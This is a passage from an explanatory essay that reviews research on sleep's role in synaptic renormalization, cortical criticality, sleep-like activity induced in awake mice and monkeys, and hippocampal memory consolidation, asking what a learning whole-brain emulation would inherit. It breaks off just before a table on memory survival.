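Marcos Frank had a different complaint. In *Erasing Synapses in Sleep* (2012), he found the hypothesis elegant but its underlying mechanisms "mysterious". Tononi and Cirelli replied in *Time to Be SHY?* (2012) that they were proposing a universal function of sleep, which different brains might carry out in different ways. Frank answered in *Why I Am Not SHY* (2013) that no theory of what sleep does is complete without the cellular mechanism. The builders of an emulation would need that mechanism too, because knowing that synaptic strengths ought to fall overnight would not give them the rules to copy. Tononi and Cirelli have since suggested some candidates, including the drop in noradrenaline, serotonin and histamine during sleep. With less of these chemicals, activity that would strengthen a synapse by day may instead weaken it or leave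 it unchanged.

### Keeping firing rates steady

The brain may also have ways to stabilize itself that don't depend on sleep. When a neuron's inputs grow stronger, it tends to fire more, and it can then weaken all its synapses until its firing returns to its usual rate. Gina Turrigiano's laboratory at Brandeis University studied the reverse case in rats by closing one eye, which at first made neurons in the visual cortex fire less. Their firing returned to normal over the following days, and in 2016 the laboratory reported that it recovered only while the rats were awake.

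In that experiment, the neurons were recovering from firing too little, so the result may not contradict the idea that homeostasis is a function of sleep. When the same laboratory reopened the closed eye in 2021, neurons fired too much and slowed down again only during sleep, which is closer to what Tononi and Cirelli predict. Together, the two results suggest that sleep corrects only firing that is too high.

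Recordings from undisturbed animals are also mixed. According to Puentes-Mestril and Aton, the fastest-firing neurons in the cortex and hippocampus slow down over a period of NREM sleep, while slower ones stay the same or speed up. This narrows the range of firing rates, whereas uniform weakening of synapses should slow nearly all the neurons. But firing rates measure synaptic strength only indirectly, because they also depend on inhibition and each neuron's excitability.

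### A model in which sleep can do either

In *A unified framework to model synaptic dynamics during the sleep–wake cycle* (2025), Kinoshita, Yamada and colleagues in Hiroki Ueda's group used simulations to study when sleep should strengthen synapses and when it should weaken them. They modeled a neuron that received input from ten others and gave it spike patterns based on recordings of sleeping and waking rats. They applied different learning rules. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it fire together, and under an anti-Hebbian rule it weakens. Both kinds exist in the mammalian cortex. The group generated more than a million combinations of settings and kept 1,000 that reproduced each rule well.

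When neurons fired at the same average rate in both states, the Hebbian rule left synapses stronger after the sleep-like pattern than after the waking one. This is because a neuron in NREM sleep concentrates its spikes in the ON periods, so it fires faster during them for the same average rate. More calcium then enters the receiving neuron, and the learning rule has a larger effect. The anti-Hebbian rule left synapses weaker after the sleep-like pattern than after the waking one, as Tononi and Cirelli predict.

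Neurons in some regions fire more in waking than in sleep. To model these neurons, Kinoshita and colleagues set the waking rate equal to the rate during the ON periods of sleep, so the OFF periods made the average rate lower in sleep. Even under the Hebbian rule, synapses then weakened in sleep if the neurons fired fast and strengthened if they fired slowly. Kinoshita and colleagues infer that sleep weakens synapses after a busy or novel day and may strengthen them after a quiet one, and that synapses in two regions could change in opposite directions on the same night.

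That would account for much of the disagreement over novelty and gentle handling. But the model is simplified: all its neurons follow a single learning rule, whereas a real cortex mixes cell types and rules, and the chemistry of sleep may change which rule applies. The model explains how both sets of experiments could be right, but it doesn't show which result is typical of a night's sleep in humans.

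### Sleep and the critical point

Keith Hengen, who doubted that the electron leak in flies explains the purpose of sleep, favors a different quantity. Many neuroscientists think that the cortex works best near a critical point, where activity neither dies out quickly nor spreads out of control. Suppose that each active unit sets off *m* others on average. Activity that starts in *A* units then involves, after *n* steps,

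A × mⁿ

units. If *m*, the branching ratio, is below 1, the activity fades. If it is above 1, the activity grows until something stops it. At exactly 1, the critical point, a signal can travel a long way without taking over the network.

In 2024 Hengen's group reported 10- to 14-day recordings from the cortex of freely moving rats. Waking experience gradually moved the cortex away from the critical point, and sleep brought it back. The cortex's distance from that point predicted a rat's later sleep and waking better than slow-wave activity did.

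Evidence from people supports the same conclusion. *Inhibitory Decay and Supercritical Brain Dynamics During Sleep Deprivation*, a brain-imaging study, scanned 26 people seven times over 36 hours awake and found that the branching ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.08. By the formula above, 50 steps at 0.98 would shrink activity to about a third of its starting size, while 50 steps at 1.08 would increase it 47-fold if nothing held it back. The scanner measures blood oxygen across whole brain regions, so these figures don't describe individual neurons. *Decline of long-range temporal correlations in the human brain during sustained wakefulness*, a study of brain waves, found that another sign of the critical state weakened as people stayed awake.

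Stronger excitatory synapses would raise the branching ratio, so synaptic renormalization may serve to protect the critical point. But weaker inhibition would raise the ratio too. In the simulation that accompanied the imaging study, reducing inhibition reproduced the change without altering excitatory synapses. It is also unclear whether the cortex has a single critical point to return to. Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026), in *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, recorded thousands of neurons in awake mice and found overlapping subnetworks at various distances from criticality.

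### What an emulation that learns would inherit

It is unclear whether sleep restores total synaptic strength, the balance between excitation and inhibition, neurons' firing rates, or the brain's distance from a critical point. This uncertainty matters less for an emulation than it might seem, because all four depend on things that an emulation of signals and synapses must contain. If waking experience disturbs them in the brain, it will also disturb them in an emulation that faithfully copies the brain's learning rules.

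The problem doesn't seem to depend on having a body either. For *In vitro Cortical Network Firing is Homeostatically Regulated* (2018), Saberi-Moghadam, Simi and colleagues grew cortical neurons in a dish and bathed them in the chemicals that keep a brain awake. Afterward, the neurons fired in longer bursts with shorter gaps. Larger doses had larger effects, somewhat as staying awake longer leads to deeper sleep.

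An emulation with frozen synapses wouldn't need to renormalize them. Their strengths would stay as they were when the builders scanned the brain, so no amount of waking would saturate them. But the emulation couldn't form lasting memories, so it would fail the requirement that a working emulation can still learn. Freezing might suit a copy that runs for an afternoon, but not one meant to continue the person's life.

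For an emulation that does learn, some of the problems in Tononi and Cirelli's argument disappear. A strong synapse takes up no more computer memory than a weak one and needs no supplies. Saturation and blurred signals remain. The builders could remove the maximum synaptic strength so that no synapse saturated, but the neuron in the example would still fire whenever either of its two strong inputs did. Raising its threshold each day to compensate would be another form of renormalization.

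Nobody knows how long a learning emulation could go without renormalization before noticeably suffering. People function, if poorly, after 36 hours awake, so one missed night would not ruin it. Small errors in copying the rules for strengthening and weakening synapses could do more harm over time. If average synaptic strength rose by a net 1 percent each day, and nothing else corrected the increase, it would grow 38-fold in a year. A brain presumably has other safeguards, including the control of firing rates that Turrigiano's laboratory studied, and the builders would need to copy those as well.

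The time of the scan matters more for synaptic strength than for waste. If human synapses change as much as those of the mice in de Vivo's study, a brain scanned late in the evening would have noticeably larger synapses than the same brain scanned in the morning. An emulation built from the evening scan would start with less capacity to learn and would need renormalizing right away.

Tononi and Cirelli argue in *The Sleeping Brain* (2023) that being cut off from the senses must be essential to the function of sleep, because otherwise animals would have evolved to do the same work while awake and avoid the danger. Driessen and colleagues have since tested this in awake mice. The argument is reasonable for animals, but natural selection could only modify existing brains. If an emulation only has to restore its total synaptic strength, software could do that at any moment by multiplying every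 strength by the same number.

The case for going offline is stronger if the emulation also has to choose which synapses to spare. That choice requires activity that ranges over a lifetime of memories, and the day's events would interfere with that activity. *Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity*, another modeling study, gives this view some support. Its simulated network moved away from the critical point when it received outside stimuli and returned when only its own spontaneous activity was running. An emulation that instead scaled every synapse by the same factor could avoid saturation without going offline, but the ratio between its strong and weak synapses would stay at the evening's 1.43, whereas selective weakening might have raised it to 1.71. Repeated every night, that difference would change which memories lasted, and the emulation's memories would gradually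 diverge from those the original would have kept.

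## Sleep-like activity induced in awake mice

Tononi and Cirelli argued that a brain must be cut off from its senses to renormalize its synapses properly. Their laboratory has since found that small parts of a mouse's cortex can do some of this renormalization while the mouse is awake. Driessen and colleagues forced neurons in awake mice to alternate between firing and silence, as neurons do in NREM sleep, and looked for the usual benefits of sleep. They posted their results in October 2025 and published them in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026.

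### Forcing neurons into ON and OFF periods

The team used optogenetics, which alters the genes of chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off. They bred two kinds of mice. In the first, light excited a class of inhibitory cells that help produce natural slow waves, and these cells silenced nearly all the neurons around them. In the second, light directly silenced the pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Each mouse had recording probes at matching points on both sides of its brain, but the light reached only one side, so the other served as a comparison.

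The researchers kept the mice awake for five hours by giving them new objects to explore. In the last half hour they added flashes of light, each of which caused an OFF period. They raised the rate from one flash per second to three and shortened each flash from 180 milliseconds to 80, because natural OFF periods also get shorter as an animal sleeps. The mice stayed awake and kept moving around the cage.

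When the mice were then allowed to sleep, slow-wave activity in the first hour of NREM sleep was lower on the treated side than on the untreated side, both in the 10 mice of the first kind (effect size 0.51) and in the 9 of the second (0.72). The difference disappeared after about three hours in the first group and five in the second. The same flashes produced no difference in five ordinary mice, whose neurons don't respond to light, so heat from the laser is an unlikely explanation.

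During this sleep, OFF periods had about the same frequency and length on both sides, but neurons on the treated side fired less synchronously in both kinds of mice. Driessen and colleagues measured synchrony by how often a spike at one recording site came within 5 milliseconds of a spike at another, and corrected for how much the neurons fired overall. Computer models predict lower synchrony if synapses have weakened, because neurons with weaker connections have less influence on when one another fire.

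It is possible that half an hour of forced firing just wore out the inhibitory cells that produce slow waves. The second kind of mouse makes this less likely, because in those mice the light acted on the pyramidal neurons instead. But their artificial waves had the opposite electrical polarity to natural ones, so this method is probably less like real sleep.

### Silence without the rhythm

Some researchers had proposed that OFF periods help only because neurons tire from firing and can rest when they fire less. To test this, the team silenced neurons steadily for 20 seconds at a time, with 60-second breaks, over the last half hour of sleep deprivation.

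According to the published timings, the flashes were on for a total of about 7.3 minutes in 30, and the steady light for about 7.5. Overall firing fell by roughly the same amount in both cases. But the flashes divided the silence into 3,600 short OFF periods, while the steady light produced only about 22 long ones.

Steady silencing did not measurably relieve sleep pressure. In the later sleep of six mice, slow-wave activity and synchrony did not differ significantly between the two sides. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers induce the memory-boosting benefits of sleep*, reports that the published version used seven mice. Adrien Peyrache of McGill University, who was not involved in the work, finds the result important because it ties the benefit to the pattern of activity. "It's not just a property of sleep, it's really a property of the dynamics," he told de Chassey (2026), in *Making waves*.

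This control is good but imperfect. Half of the six mice had been awake for only three hours instead of five, so they had less sleep pressure to relieve. The team also gave both treatments to five mice of the first kind, and in every one, alternation lowered later slow-wave activity more than steady silencing did. However, steady silencing seems to have lowered it slightly too, with an effect size of 0.21 (p = 0.063) against 0.26 for alternation (p = 0.016). Alternation clearly works better, but with so few mice it's hard to rule out an effect of silence alone.

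### Synapses and memory

In the next experiment, the researchers lit a larger area of the parietal cortex on one side, again for the last half hour of five hours awake. They killed the mice before any could sleep and compared tissue from the two sides. Synapses on the lit side had fewer AMPA receptors containing the subunit GluA1, and fewer of the GluA1 subunits carried a chemical tag associated with strong synapses. Both changes appeared in each kind of light-sensitive mouse but not in ordinary mice, with eight animals in each group. The changes were about as large as those after natural NREM sleep.

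Tononi and Cirelli had suggested that synapses weaken in sleep partly because noradrenaline falls. These mice were awake, so their noradrenaline was presumably high, yet their synapses still weakened. Driessen and colleagues infer that low noradrenaline may allow the cortex to enter ON and OFF periods but may not be necessary for the weakening that follows. They did not measure noradrenaline, and the light might have changed its level locally.

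Measurements of a whole piece of tissue also can't show which synapses weakened, so the AMPA results are compatible with either uniform or selective weakening.

A memory test provides some evidence that the weakening did not erase what the mice had learned. Mice of the first kind spent 15 minutes in a box whose floor had a single texture. Nine could then sleep for an hour, 13 had to stay awake, and eight stayed awake while flashes induced OFF periods in motor and touch areas on both sides of the brain. A day later, half of the floor had a new texture. Mice prefer novelty, so a mouse that remembers the old texture should spend more time on the new one.

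The mice that had stayed awake without the flashes did worse than those that had slept (p = 0.03) and those that had received the flashes (p = 0.01). The sleep and flash groups did not differ significantly. The team chose these brain areas because an earlier study had found that this memory depends on slow waves there.

The sleeping mice were asleep for an average of only 45 percent of the hour, while the flashes copied a full hour of NREM sleep recorded from a sleep-deprived mouse. So the experiment shows that a large amount of the induced pattern can replace a short nap. Mice in the other two groups could also sleep normally after the first hour.

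The team did not repeat the steady-silencing control for AMPA receptors or memory, which is a bigger gap. Experiences during the hour awake may interfere with a new memory, and silencing the relevant areas might protect it whether or not the silencing is rhythmic. The evidence that alternation matters more than silence therefore comes only from slow-wave activity and synchrony.

### A similar result in monkeys

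In 2024, a team led by Natasha Kharas and Valentin Dragoi reached a related conclusion using monkeys and electrical stimulation. *New study hints at how naps improve performance* (Young, 2025) reports that five macaques judged whether two briefly flashed images were the same, napped or rested awake for half an hour, and then repeated the task. Only the monkeys that had napped improved. Their neurons also fired less synchronously after the nap, which did not happen after quiet rest.

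The researchers next kept the monkeys awake during the break and stimulated V4, a visual area, four times a second, roughly the rhythm of slow waves. Performance improved and synchrony fell, much as they had after a nap.

Together, the monkey and mouse experiments are decent evidence that a sleep-like rhythm can supply some benefits of sleep in an awake animal. They support Tononi and Cirelli's explanation less clearly. Neurons fired faster after the monkeys' naps, according to Weill Cornell, but more slowly on the treated side in the mice. According to Houston Methodist's *New insights into sleep uncover key mechanisms related to cognitive function*, Dragoi's team explained its results with a network model in which sleep weakens both excitatory and inhibitory connections, but the inhibitory ones more. This makes the network more excitable after sleep, whereas weakening only the excitatory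 connections would make it less so.

### Local sleep and its cost

Parts of a tired brain enter OFF periods without laser stimulation, which researchers call local sleep. Vyazovskiy and colleagues kept 11 rats awake for four hours and found that OFF periods in the motor cortex were 58 percent more frequent in the last hour than in the first. Most were confined to one of the two areas recorded. In the frontal area, 77 percent occurred while neurons in the parietal area kept firing.

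The rats looked fully awake but made more mistakes. They had learned to reach for sugar pellets, and they succeeded in 42 percent of attempts when no OFF period had occurred in the frontal cortex just beforehand, but in only 26 percent when one had. OFF periods in the parietal cortex made no difference, which suggests that the harm depends on whether the animal is using the affected area at that moment.

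Nir, Andrillon and colleagues (2017), in *Selective neuronal lapses precede human cognitive lapses following sleep deprivation*, looked for something similar in 12 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients sorted pictures into faces and other things. When a patient was unusually slow, neurons that responded to the picture did so 17 percent more weakly and 27 milliseconds later than when the patient was quick. Nearby neurons that didn't respond to the picture fired at their usual rate. Nir and colleagues recorded too few neurons at each site to tell whether these lapses involved true OFF periods.

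Sleep pressure keeps rising in animals that have plenty of local sleep, which is puzzling if ON and OFF periods relieve that pressure. NIH's *Researchers trigger sleep’s restorative effect in parts of the awake brain* (2026) suggests that these episodes may be too sporadic and brief to help. During sleep deprivation, the rats' parietal cortex had about 38 OFF periods a minute, lasting 79 milliseconds on average, so OFF periods took up about 5 percent of the time. Driessen's flashes silenced the mouse cortex for about 24 percent of the time. The difference fits NIH's explanation, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different species and different definitions of an OFF period.

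Driessen and colleagues did not test how well the mice performed tasks that required the treated areas while the light was flashing. The mice could walk around and explore, but if they were like the rats, they would have been clumsy at such tasks.

### How much of sleep this replaces

The experiments covered small patches of cortex and lasted 30 minutes to an hour. Luis de Lecea, a sleep researcher at Stanford University, told de Chassey that it's unclear whether the method would work in other parts of the cortex. Peyrache said nobody knows whether treating one region would reduce the whole brain's need for sleep. Comparing the two sides of one brain can't show whether it does, because a change in the whole animal's need for sleep would affect both sides.

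The memory results come from one simple task, and no animal had to survive on the treatment for days or weeks. The mouse experiments also come from the laboratory that proposed the hypothesis they support. That's no reason to dismiss them, especially given the monkey results, but an independent group should repeat the comparison between alternation and steady silence with more animals.

Driessen and colleagues doubt that local treatment could replace sleep completely, even though some animals sleep with half the brain at a time. They think full disconnection is probably still necessary for memories that involve circuits across the whole brain.

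### The pattern in an emulation

Earlier research left open whether slow waves cause the benefits of NREM sleep or only accompany them. These experiments suggest that the waves, or at least the alternation that produces them, cause the benefits. An emulation that kept the brain's learning rules would then need that alternation, or an edit that changed its synapses in the same way. Letting the emulated person sit quietly or lowering every neuron's firing rate would not be enough, and pausing the program would leave the synapses unchanged.

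On the other hand, the pattern might not have to run everywhere at once. Software could force any group of simulated neurons into OFF periods without implants or altered genes. If each region needed *h* hours of the pattern per day and the emulation never went fully offline, the average share of the brain running the pattern at any moment would be

*h* / 24

If each region needed only half an hour of sleep-like activity a day, about 2 percent of the brain would be in that state at a time. If each region needed six hours, roughly the NREM sleep in a normal night, the share would be 25 percent. The mouse experiments show only that half an hour lowers slow-wave activity for the next few hours, so the true share could be anywhere in that range or above it.

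At 2 percent, the operators could probably choose regions the person wasn't using, such as motor areas for the hand during a conversation, but this would be much harder at 25 percent. *The missing cost of ecological sleep loss* cites a mathematical model by Lima and Rattenborg in which mixing sleep and waking is maladaptive because the parts of a brain depend on one another. The rats' missed pellets are an example of what can go wrong. An emulation could avoid physical danger while parts of it slept, but it would still think less well.

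Keeping a faithful emulation awake would not avoid this problem either. In *Spatially structured heterogeneity shapes large-scale cortical dynamics*, a computer model of the human cortex developed slow waves in some regions while others stayed in a waking state. This happened at intermediate settings for adaptation, the tendency of neurons to become less responsive after they fire. An emulation that copied the brain's response to long waking would probably have similar lapses, at times and in regions nobody had chosen. Scheduling the sleep-like activity would at least let operators decide which abilities to impair and when.

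## Consolidating memories

Memory consolidation is the process by which new memories become stable and connect with old ones. Driessen's mice missed an hour's sleep after learning a floor texture and still remembered it a day later, but memories that last for years may need something more. According to the leading theory, the brain first records an experience in the hippocampus, then replays it during sleep until the cortex has learned it too.

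### Why a brain might have two memory stores

In 1957 Scoville and Milner described H.M., a patient whose surgeons had removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain to control his epilepsy. H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events, although he could still learn skills such as tracing a figure in a mirror. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation but had kept older ones. In some people with similar damage, the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more.

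Animals show the same pattern over shorter periods. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) discusses two experiments in which researchers damaged the hippocampus of rats at various times after the rats had learned something. Rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of learning performed no better than chance, while rats whose hippocampus was damaged later did much better. The second group had more time to forget, so ordinary fading can't explain the difference. Their memories must have come to depend less on the hippocampus.

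McClelland and colleagues used artificial neural networks to explain why a brain might work this way. These are programs that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units, somewhat as a brain adjusts its synapses. One network learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. It went through them all 500 times, changing its connections only slightly each time. By the 200th pass it had separated plants from animals, and by the 500th it had also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. After learning that a sparrow is a bird, it could answer other questions about sparrows without further training.

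The researchers then taught the network that a penguin is a bird that swims but can't fly. When they repeatedly presented only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly but began to treat other animals as flightless swimmers too, which badly damaged its knowledge of birds. It learned more slowly but lost almost nothing when they mixed the penguin facts in with the old ones, a method called interleaved learning.

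Unrelated facts can cause even more damage. In an experiment by McCloskey and Cohen, a network learned a list of word pairs, then a second list that gave the same words new partners. People can still recall more than half of the first list after this, but the network lost nearly all of it before getting any of the second list right, a failure they called catastrophic interference.

A simple learning rule shows why one store can't easily do both jobs:

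change in w = ε × (x − w)

Here w is the strength of a connection, x is the strength the latest experience alone would give it, and ε is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.5, the last four experiences determine 94 percent of w, so the connection mostly records recent events. If ε is 0.01, they determine only 4 percent, and w reflects an average over a long history. A system that learns slowly is good at finding what is generally true but keeps almost nothing of any single event.

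McClelland and colleagues therefore propose that the hippocampus learns each event quickly and then reinstates it in the cortex many times, interleaved with other experience. The cortex changes a little each time, so it can absorb the new memory without damaging the old ones. This argument requires repetition and mixing but not sleep, although sleep is an obvious time for both.

Later work complicates this division. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* argues that there is too little evidence for two stores with such different speeds. People can also learn the structure of a new situation within minutes, and *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* describes work that implicates the hippocampus in this learning as well. According to the modeling study *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways*, the cortex may quickly absorb a new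 fact that fits existing knowledge, while some memories may depend on the hippocampus for life.

### The proposed sequence in NREM sleep

Lutz, Harkotte and Born (2026), in *Sleep's Contribution to Memory Formation*, review the evidence for the theory, which Jan Born helped develop. The main events of a typical cycle are:

1. The cortex produces a slow wave, with an OFF period followed by an ON period.
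2. During the ON period, the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, generates a sleep spindle. This is a burst of activity at about 12 to 15 cycles per second that swells and fades.
3. The hippocampus produces ripples, much faster and shorter bursts, which tend to fall in the troughs of the spindle. During a ripple, cells that were active in an earlier experience fire again, often in the original order but 5 to 20 times faster. This is replay.
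4. Related patterns appear in the cortex about 40 to 50 milliseconds later.
5. Synapses between the active cortical neurons strengthen a little.

Over weeks or months, many such cycles would let the cortex reproduce the memory with less help from the hippocampus. In one experiment, people learned where faces belonged on a screen and then took a nap. Over the next three months, the hippocampus contributed less to their recall and the front of the cortex contributed more.

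The full sequence of slow wave, spindle and ripple appears to be uncommon. About 50 to 80 percent of spindles coincide with a slow wave, but only 7 to 15 percent of slow waves coincide with a spindle. Fewer than 5 percent of slow waves come with both a spindle and a ripple, though researchers probably missed some ripples because they recorded them at only one spot.

Timing nonetheless seems to matter. Researchers used light to trigger spindles in sleeping mice, and the mice's memory improved only when the spindles fell in ON periods. In another experiment, rats learned to control the firing of particular neurons in their motor cortex. In later sleep, disturbing those neurons during the slowest waves, below one per second, made the rats worse at the task, but disturbing them during waves of one to four per second made the rats better at it.

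Some slow waves may preserve memories while others weaken them, which would allow consolidation and synaptic renormalization to happen in the same night. Researchers still disagree about how to tell the two kinds of wave apart. If the difference is real, an emulation could have the right amount of slow-wave activity and still keep the wrong memories.

### Replay in rats

The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) recorded from 49, 74 and 69 cells in three rats as the rats slept, searched for food, and slept again, for about 20 minutes each time. The researchers compared pairs of cells whose preferred spots overlapped, which fired together as the rat ran around, with pairs whose spots were far apart.

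The overlapping pairs fired within a tenth of a second of each other more often in the later sleep than in the earlier one. Pairs with separate spots showed no increase. The effect was stronger during ripples. It faded with a time constant of about 12 minutes, so about 8 percent of it would remain after half an hour. However, Lutz and colleagues cite a later study in which reactivation continued for several hours after a new experience.

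Wilson and McNaughton showed that the sleeping hippocampus repeats some of the day's activity, but not that the repetition helps memory. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues tested this in rats that were learning which three of a maze's eight arms held food. In the hour of rest after each day's training, they detected each ripple as it began and cut it short with a small electric pulse. These rats learned more slowly than rats that received pulses outside ripples, so the pulses alone don't explain the slower learning. *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* (2010) reports the same conclusion from rats that each learned two tasks and had their ripples disrupted after only one. But resting rats are awake some of the time, so neither experiment isolates the effect of sleep.

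The most specific experiment is a more recent one that Lutz and colleagues review. Rats learned the locations of goals in different environments, and researchers interrupted the replay of only one environment. The rats later had trouble remembering the goals in that environment but not elsewhere. A general disturbance of sleep or of the hippocampus should have harmed memory of the other environments too. When researchers instead lengthened the ripples of rats learning a maze, the rats remembered it better.

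The hippocampus may also help consolidate memories that don't depend on it at first. Rats can recognize a familiar object without a working hippocampus, and sleeping after they saw the object helped them recognize it three weeks later. When researchers shut down the hippocampus with a drug during that sleep, the benefit disappeared. People with damage to the hippocampus learned a sequence of finger taps as well as healthy people did, but they lost some of the skill overnight, while the healthy people kept it.

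Some evidence supports the interleaving that McClelland and colleagues proposed. During NREM sleep, a mouse's pupils slowly narrow and widen. When researchers suppressed ripples while the pupils were narrow, the mice had trouble with recent memories. The mice replayed older memories while their pupils were wide. Alternating between new and old memories could protect the old ones, though nobody has shown that it does so the way the penguin simulation suggests.

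### Cueing memories in sleeping people

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, and they can't interrupt ripples in healthy volunteers, but they can try to prompt replay. In targeted memory reactivation, people learn something while they smell an odor or hear a sound, and experimenters then present the same cue to them while they sleep. *An update on recent advances in targeted memory reactivation during sleep* (Carbone and Diekelmann, 2024) describes rapid growth in this research over the past decade.

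In 2007 Björn Rasch and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Odor cues during slow-wave sleep prompt declarative memory consolidation*. People who had smelled an odor while learning remembered more if they smelled it again during deep sleep. The odor improved declarative memory, the kind that people can consciously recall, such as facts and events, but not memory for skills. It also did not help when the experimenters presented it during REM sleep or waking, or when people had not smelled it while learning. This last result makes it unlikely that the odor simply improved sleep.

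In *Odor-evoked category reactivation in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex during sleep*, people learned the locations of animals, buildings, faces and tools, with each category paired with its own odor, such as cedar or garlic. The researchers then released the odors while the participants were in deep sleep in a brain scanner. They found that an odor could reactivate its category in part of the frontal cortex, and that this reactivation was linked to better memory.

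Cueing is less reliable at home. *Effects of targeted memory reactivation during sleep at home* (Göldi and Rasch, 2019) tested 66 young people who learned Dutch vocabulary and played some of the words while they slept on three nights. Overall, the playback improved memory only in people who said it had not disturbed them, and it impaired memory in those disturbed by the words themselves. For the whole group, the benefit was significant only on the third night, perhaps because people had got used to the sounds.

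Cueing people who are awake seems to do less. *Awake targeted memory reactivation doesn't work* reports three studies, one with a slightly negative effect and two with none. But the researchers based their sample sizes on the effects in sleep studies, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

### How much sleep helps people remember

The first hint that sleep helps memory came from Hermann Ebbinghaus's 1885 study of forgetting. Between about nine hours and one day after learning nonsense syllables, he forgot only 2.1 percent of the material. Over the next 24 hours he forgot three times as much. As *Memory for Semantically Related and Unrelated Declarative Information* notes, he had spent much of the earlier interval asleep, but he rejected sleep as the explanation. In 1924 Jenkins and Dallenbach found that their two volunteers remembered syllables better after sleeping than after the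 same time awake.

Jenkins and Dallenbach thought that sleep only protected memories from interference by new experiences. This passive explanation is still plausible. Fjell and Walhovd accept that sleep between learning and testing tends to help, but they say researchers don't agree that it plays an active role. Quiet rest while awake might help as much, because it also reduces interference.

Researchers can distinguish between the explanations by giving everyone a night's sleep and a day awake, but varying which comes first. *To Sleep, to Strive, or Both* (2011) reports that people forgot more over 12 hours awake than over 24 hours that began with sleep and ended with a day awake. Sleep had apparently made the memories more resistant to the day that followed. This counts against the idea that sleep merely shelters memories, since that protection should end when a person wakes up. But it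 fits another version of the passive theory, in which consolidation runs whenever the brain isn't forming new memories. Sleeping soon after learning would then help only by letting consolidation start earlier.

The advantage may also disappear quickly. In the preregistered study *Sleep bolsters schematically incongruent memories*, people who had slept remembered more after 12 hours than people who had stayed awake. The difference was gone by 24 hours, when the second group had slept too. *Sleep after learning aids the consolidation of factual knowledge, but not relearning* tested people a week later. The effect of sleep was 0.35 (not statistically significant) for facts they were certain of and 0.60 for facts they were less sure of.

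Some prominent results have not held up well. Early experiments found that sleep protected memories of word pairs against interference from new pairs, but *A complementary learning systems model of how sleep moderates retrieval practice effects* cites two later studies that failed to replicate this. *Memory retention following acoustic stimulation in slow-wave sleep* (Harlow, Jané and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments in which researchers played bursts of noise to strengthen people's slow waves. The estimated effect size for memory was large in 2013, at 0.99, but declined steadily through 2021. Fjell and Walhovd quote a review that calls sleep's effect on memory "smaller, more task-specific, less robust and less long-lasting than previously assumed".

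Lutz and colleagues take experiments that strengthen slow waves as proof that the waves help consolidate memory, but Harlow's results make this hard to accept in humans. Their better reply is that sleep helps some memories more than others. In one study, people remembered weak and indirect associations better after sleep, but sleep made no difference to strong ones. In another, sleep helped more with implausible pairings, such as "elephant" with "red", than with plausible ones. A test that averages over all kinds of memory could miss these effects.

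That may well be true, but selectivity can also be used to explain away any negative result. The evidence that sleep helps people find general rules is also mixed. In a well-known experiment, people were much more likely to discover a hidden rule in a number task after a night's sleep. Some later studies found the same effect, others found no benefit, and in one study people who had slept did worse at learning complex categories.

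Rodent studies provide good evidence that replay helps store memories, though nobody knows how much a night's sleep helps people store them. Most human experiments cover a day or a week, but the theory concerns changes that take months. A small nightly effect could matter a great deal if it accumulates, or very little if waking replay later makes up the difference.

### Replay while awake

Rats also replay experiences when they pause between runs through a maze. Waking replay can run forward or backward, and it can trace a route that the animal is about to take. This suggests that it helps with planning, and it seems to help with learning too. *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory* (Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues, 2012) reports that rats learning a route performed worse when their waking ripples were interrupted. In mice, Roux (2017) silenced some place cells during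 waking ripples at the goals of a maze. Those cells later changed their preferred spots, while other place cells largely kept theirs.

Both experiments interfered with ripples during the task itself. For an emulation that never slept, the question is whether waking replay could do the slower work of changing the cortex. Several results suggest that it might not:

- When researchers suppressed the hippocampus of awake rats after learning, the rats' memory for objects improved. Doing the same during sleep abolished the benefit of sleep.
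- Prompting a fear memory during deep sleep strengthened it in both rats and people, whereas prompting it during waking weakened it.
- In recordings from people with electrodes in their brains, replay of pictures that they later remembered coincided with ripples during NREM sleep but not during waking.

Lutz and colleagues suggest that waking replay supports consolidation only soon after learning and in the same surroundings. Later or elsewhere, it may cause interference. They also offer an explanation based on acetylcholine, a signaling chemical that is plentiful in the waking brain and suppresses the output of the hippocampus to the rest of the brain. While we are awake, information therefore flows mainly from the cortex to the hippocampus, which suits recording new events. In deep sleep, acetylcholine is low and information flows mainly the other way.

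If this is correct, recording and consolidating conflict, and sleep resolves the conflict by letting the brain alternate between them. But the argument only concerns which direction of flow dominates, so it doesn't rule out a smaller flow to the cortex during waking. Waking replay is also associated with better recall in some studies. No experiment has kept an animal awake for months with its waking replay intact to see how much of its memory survives.

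### Memory in an emulation that never sleeps

Waking builds up a backlog of recent memories that still depend on the hippocampus, and consolidation reduces it. This is the closest consolidation comes to restoring something that waking has worn away, as waste removal is supposed to do. The recent memories consist of synaptic strengths, so even a simple emulation would contain the backlog. Consolidation is therefore a computational function, and a faithful emulation that goes on learning needs it.

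It's less clear that consolidation needs an offline period. Replay takes little time. In Wilson and McNaughton's rats, bursts of ripples lasted 74 milliseconds on average, with 1.7 seconds between them, so they filled only about 4 percent of deep sleep. If time were the only obstacle, an emulation could probably fit replay into pauses in the day. The more likely obstacle is that recording memories conflicts with consolidating them. An emulation would inherit this conflict along with the brain's circuits and the effects of acetylcholine. Resting quietly to consolidate memories would also mean going offline, though perhaps for less time than a night's sleep.

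A small model shows how long a test might have to run to settle the matter. Suppose that, of the memories still in the backlog, a fraction c per day reaches the cortex and stays there, while a fraction d per day is lost. The share of one day's memories that survives after t days is then

c/(c + d) + d/(c + d) × e^(−(c + d)t)

The table uses an invented value of 3 percent for d and three invented values for c:

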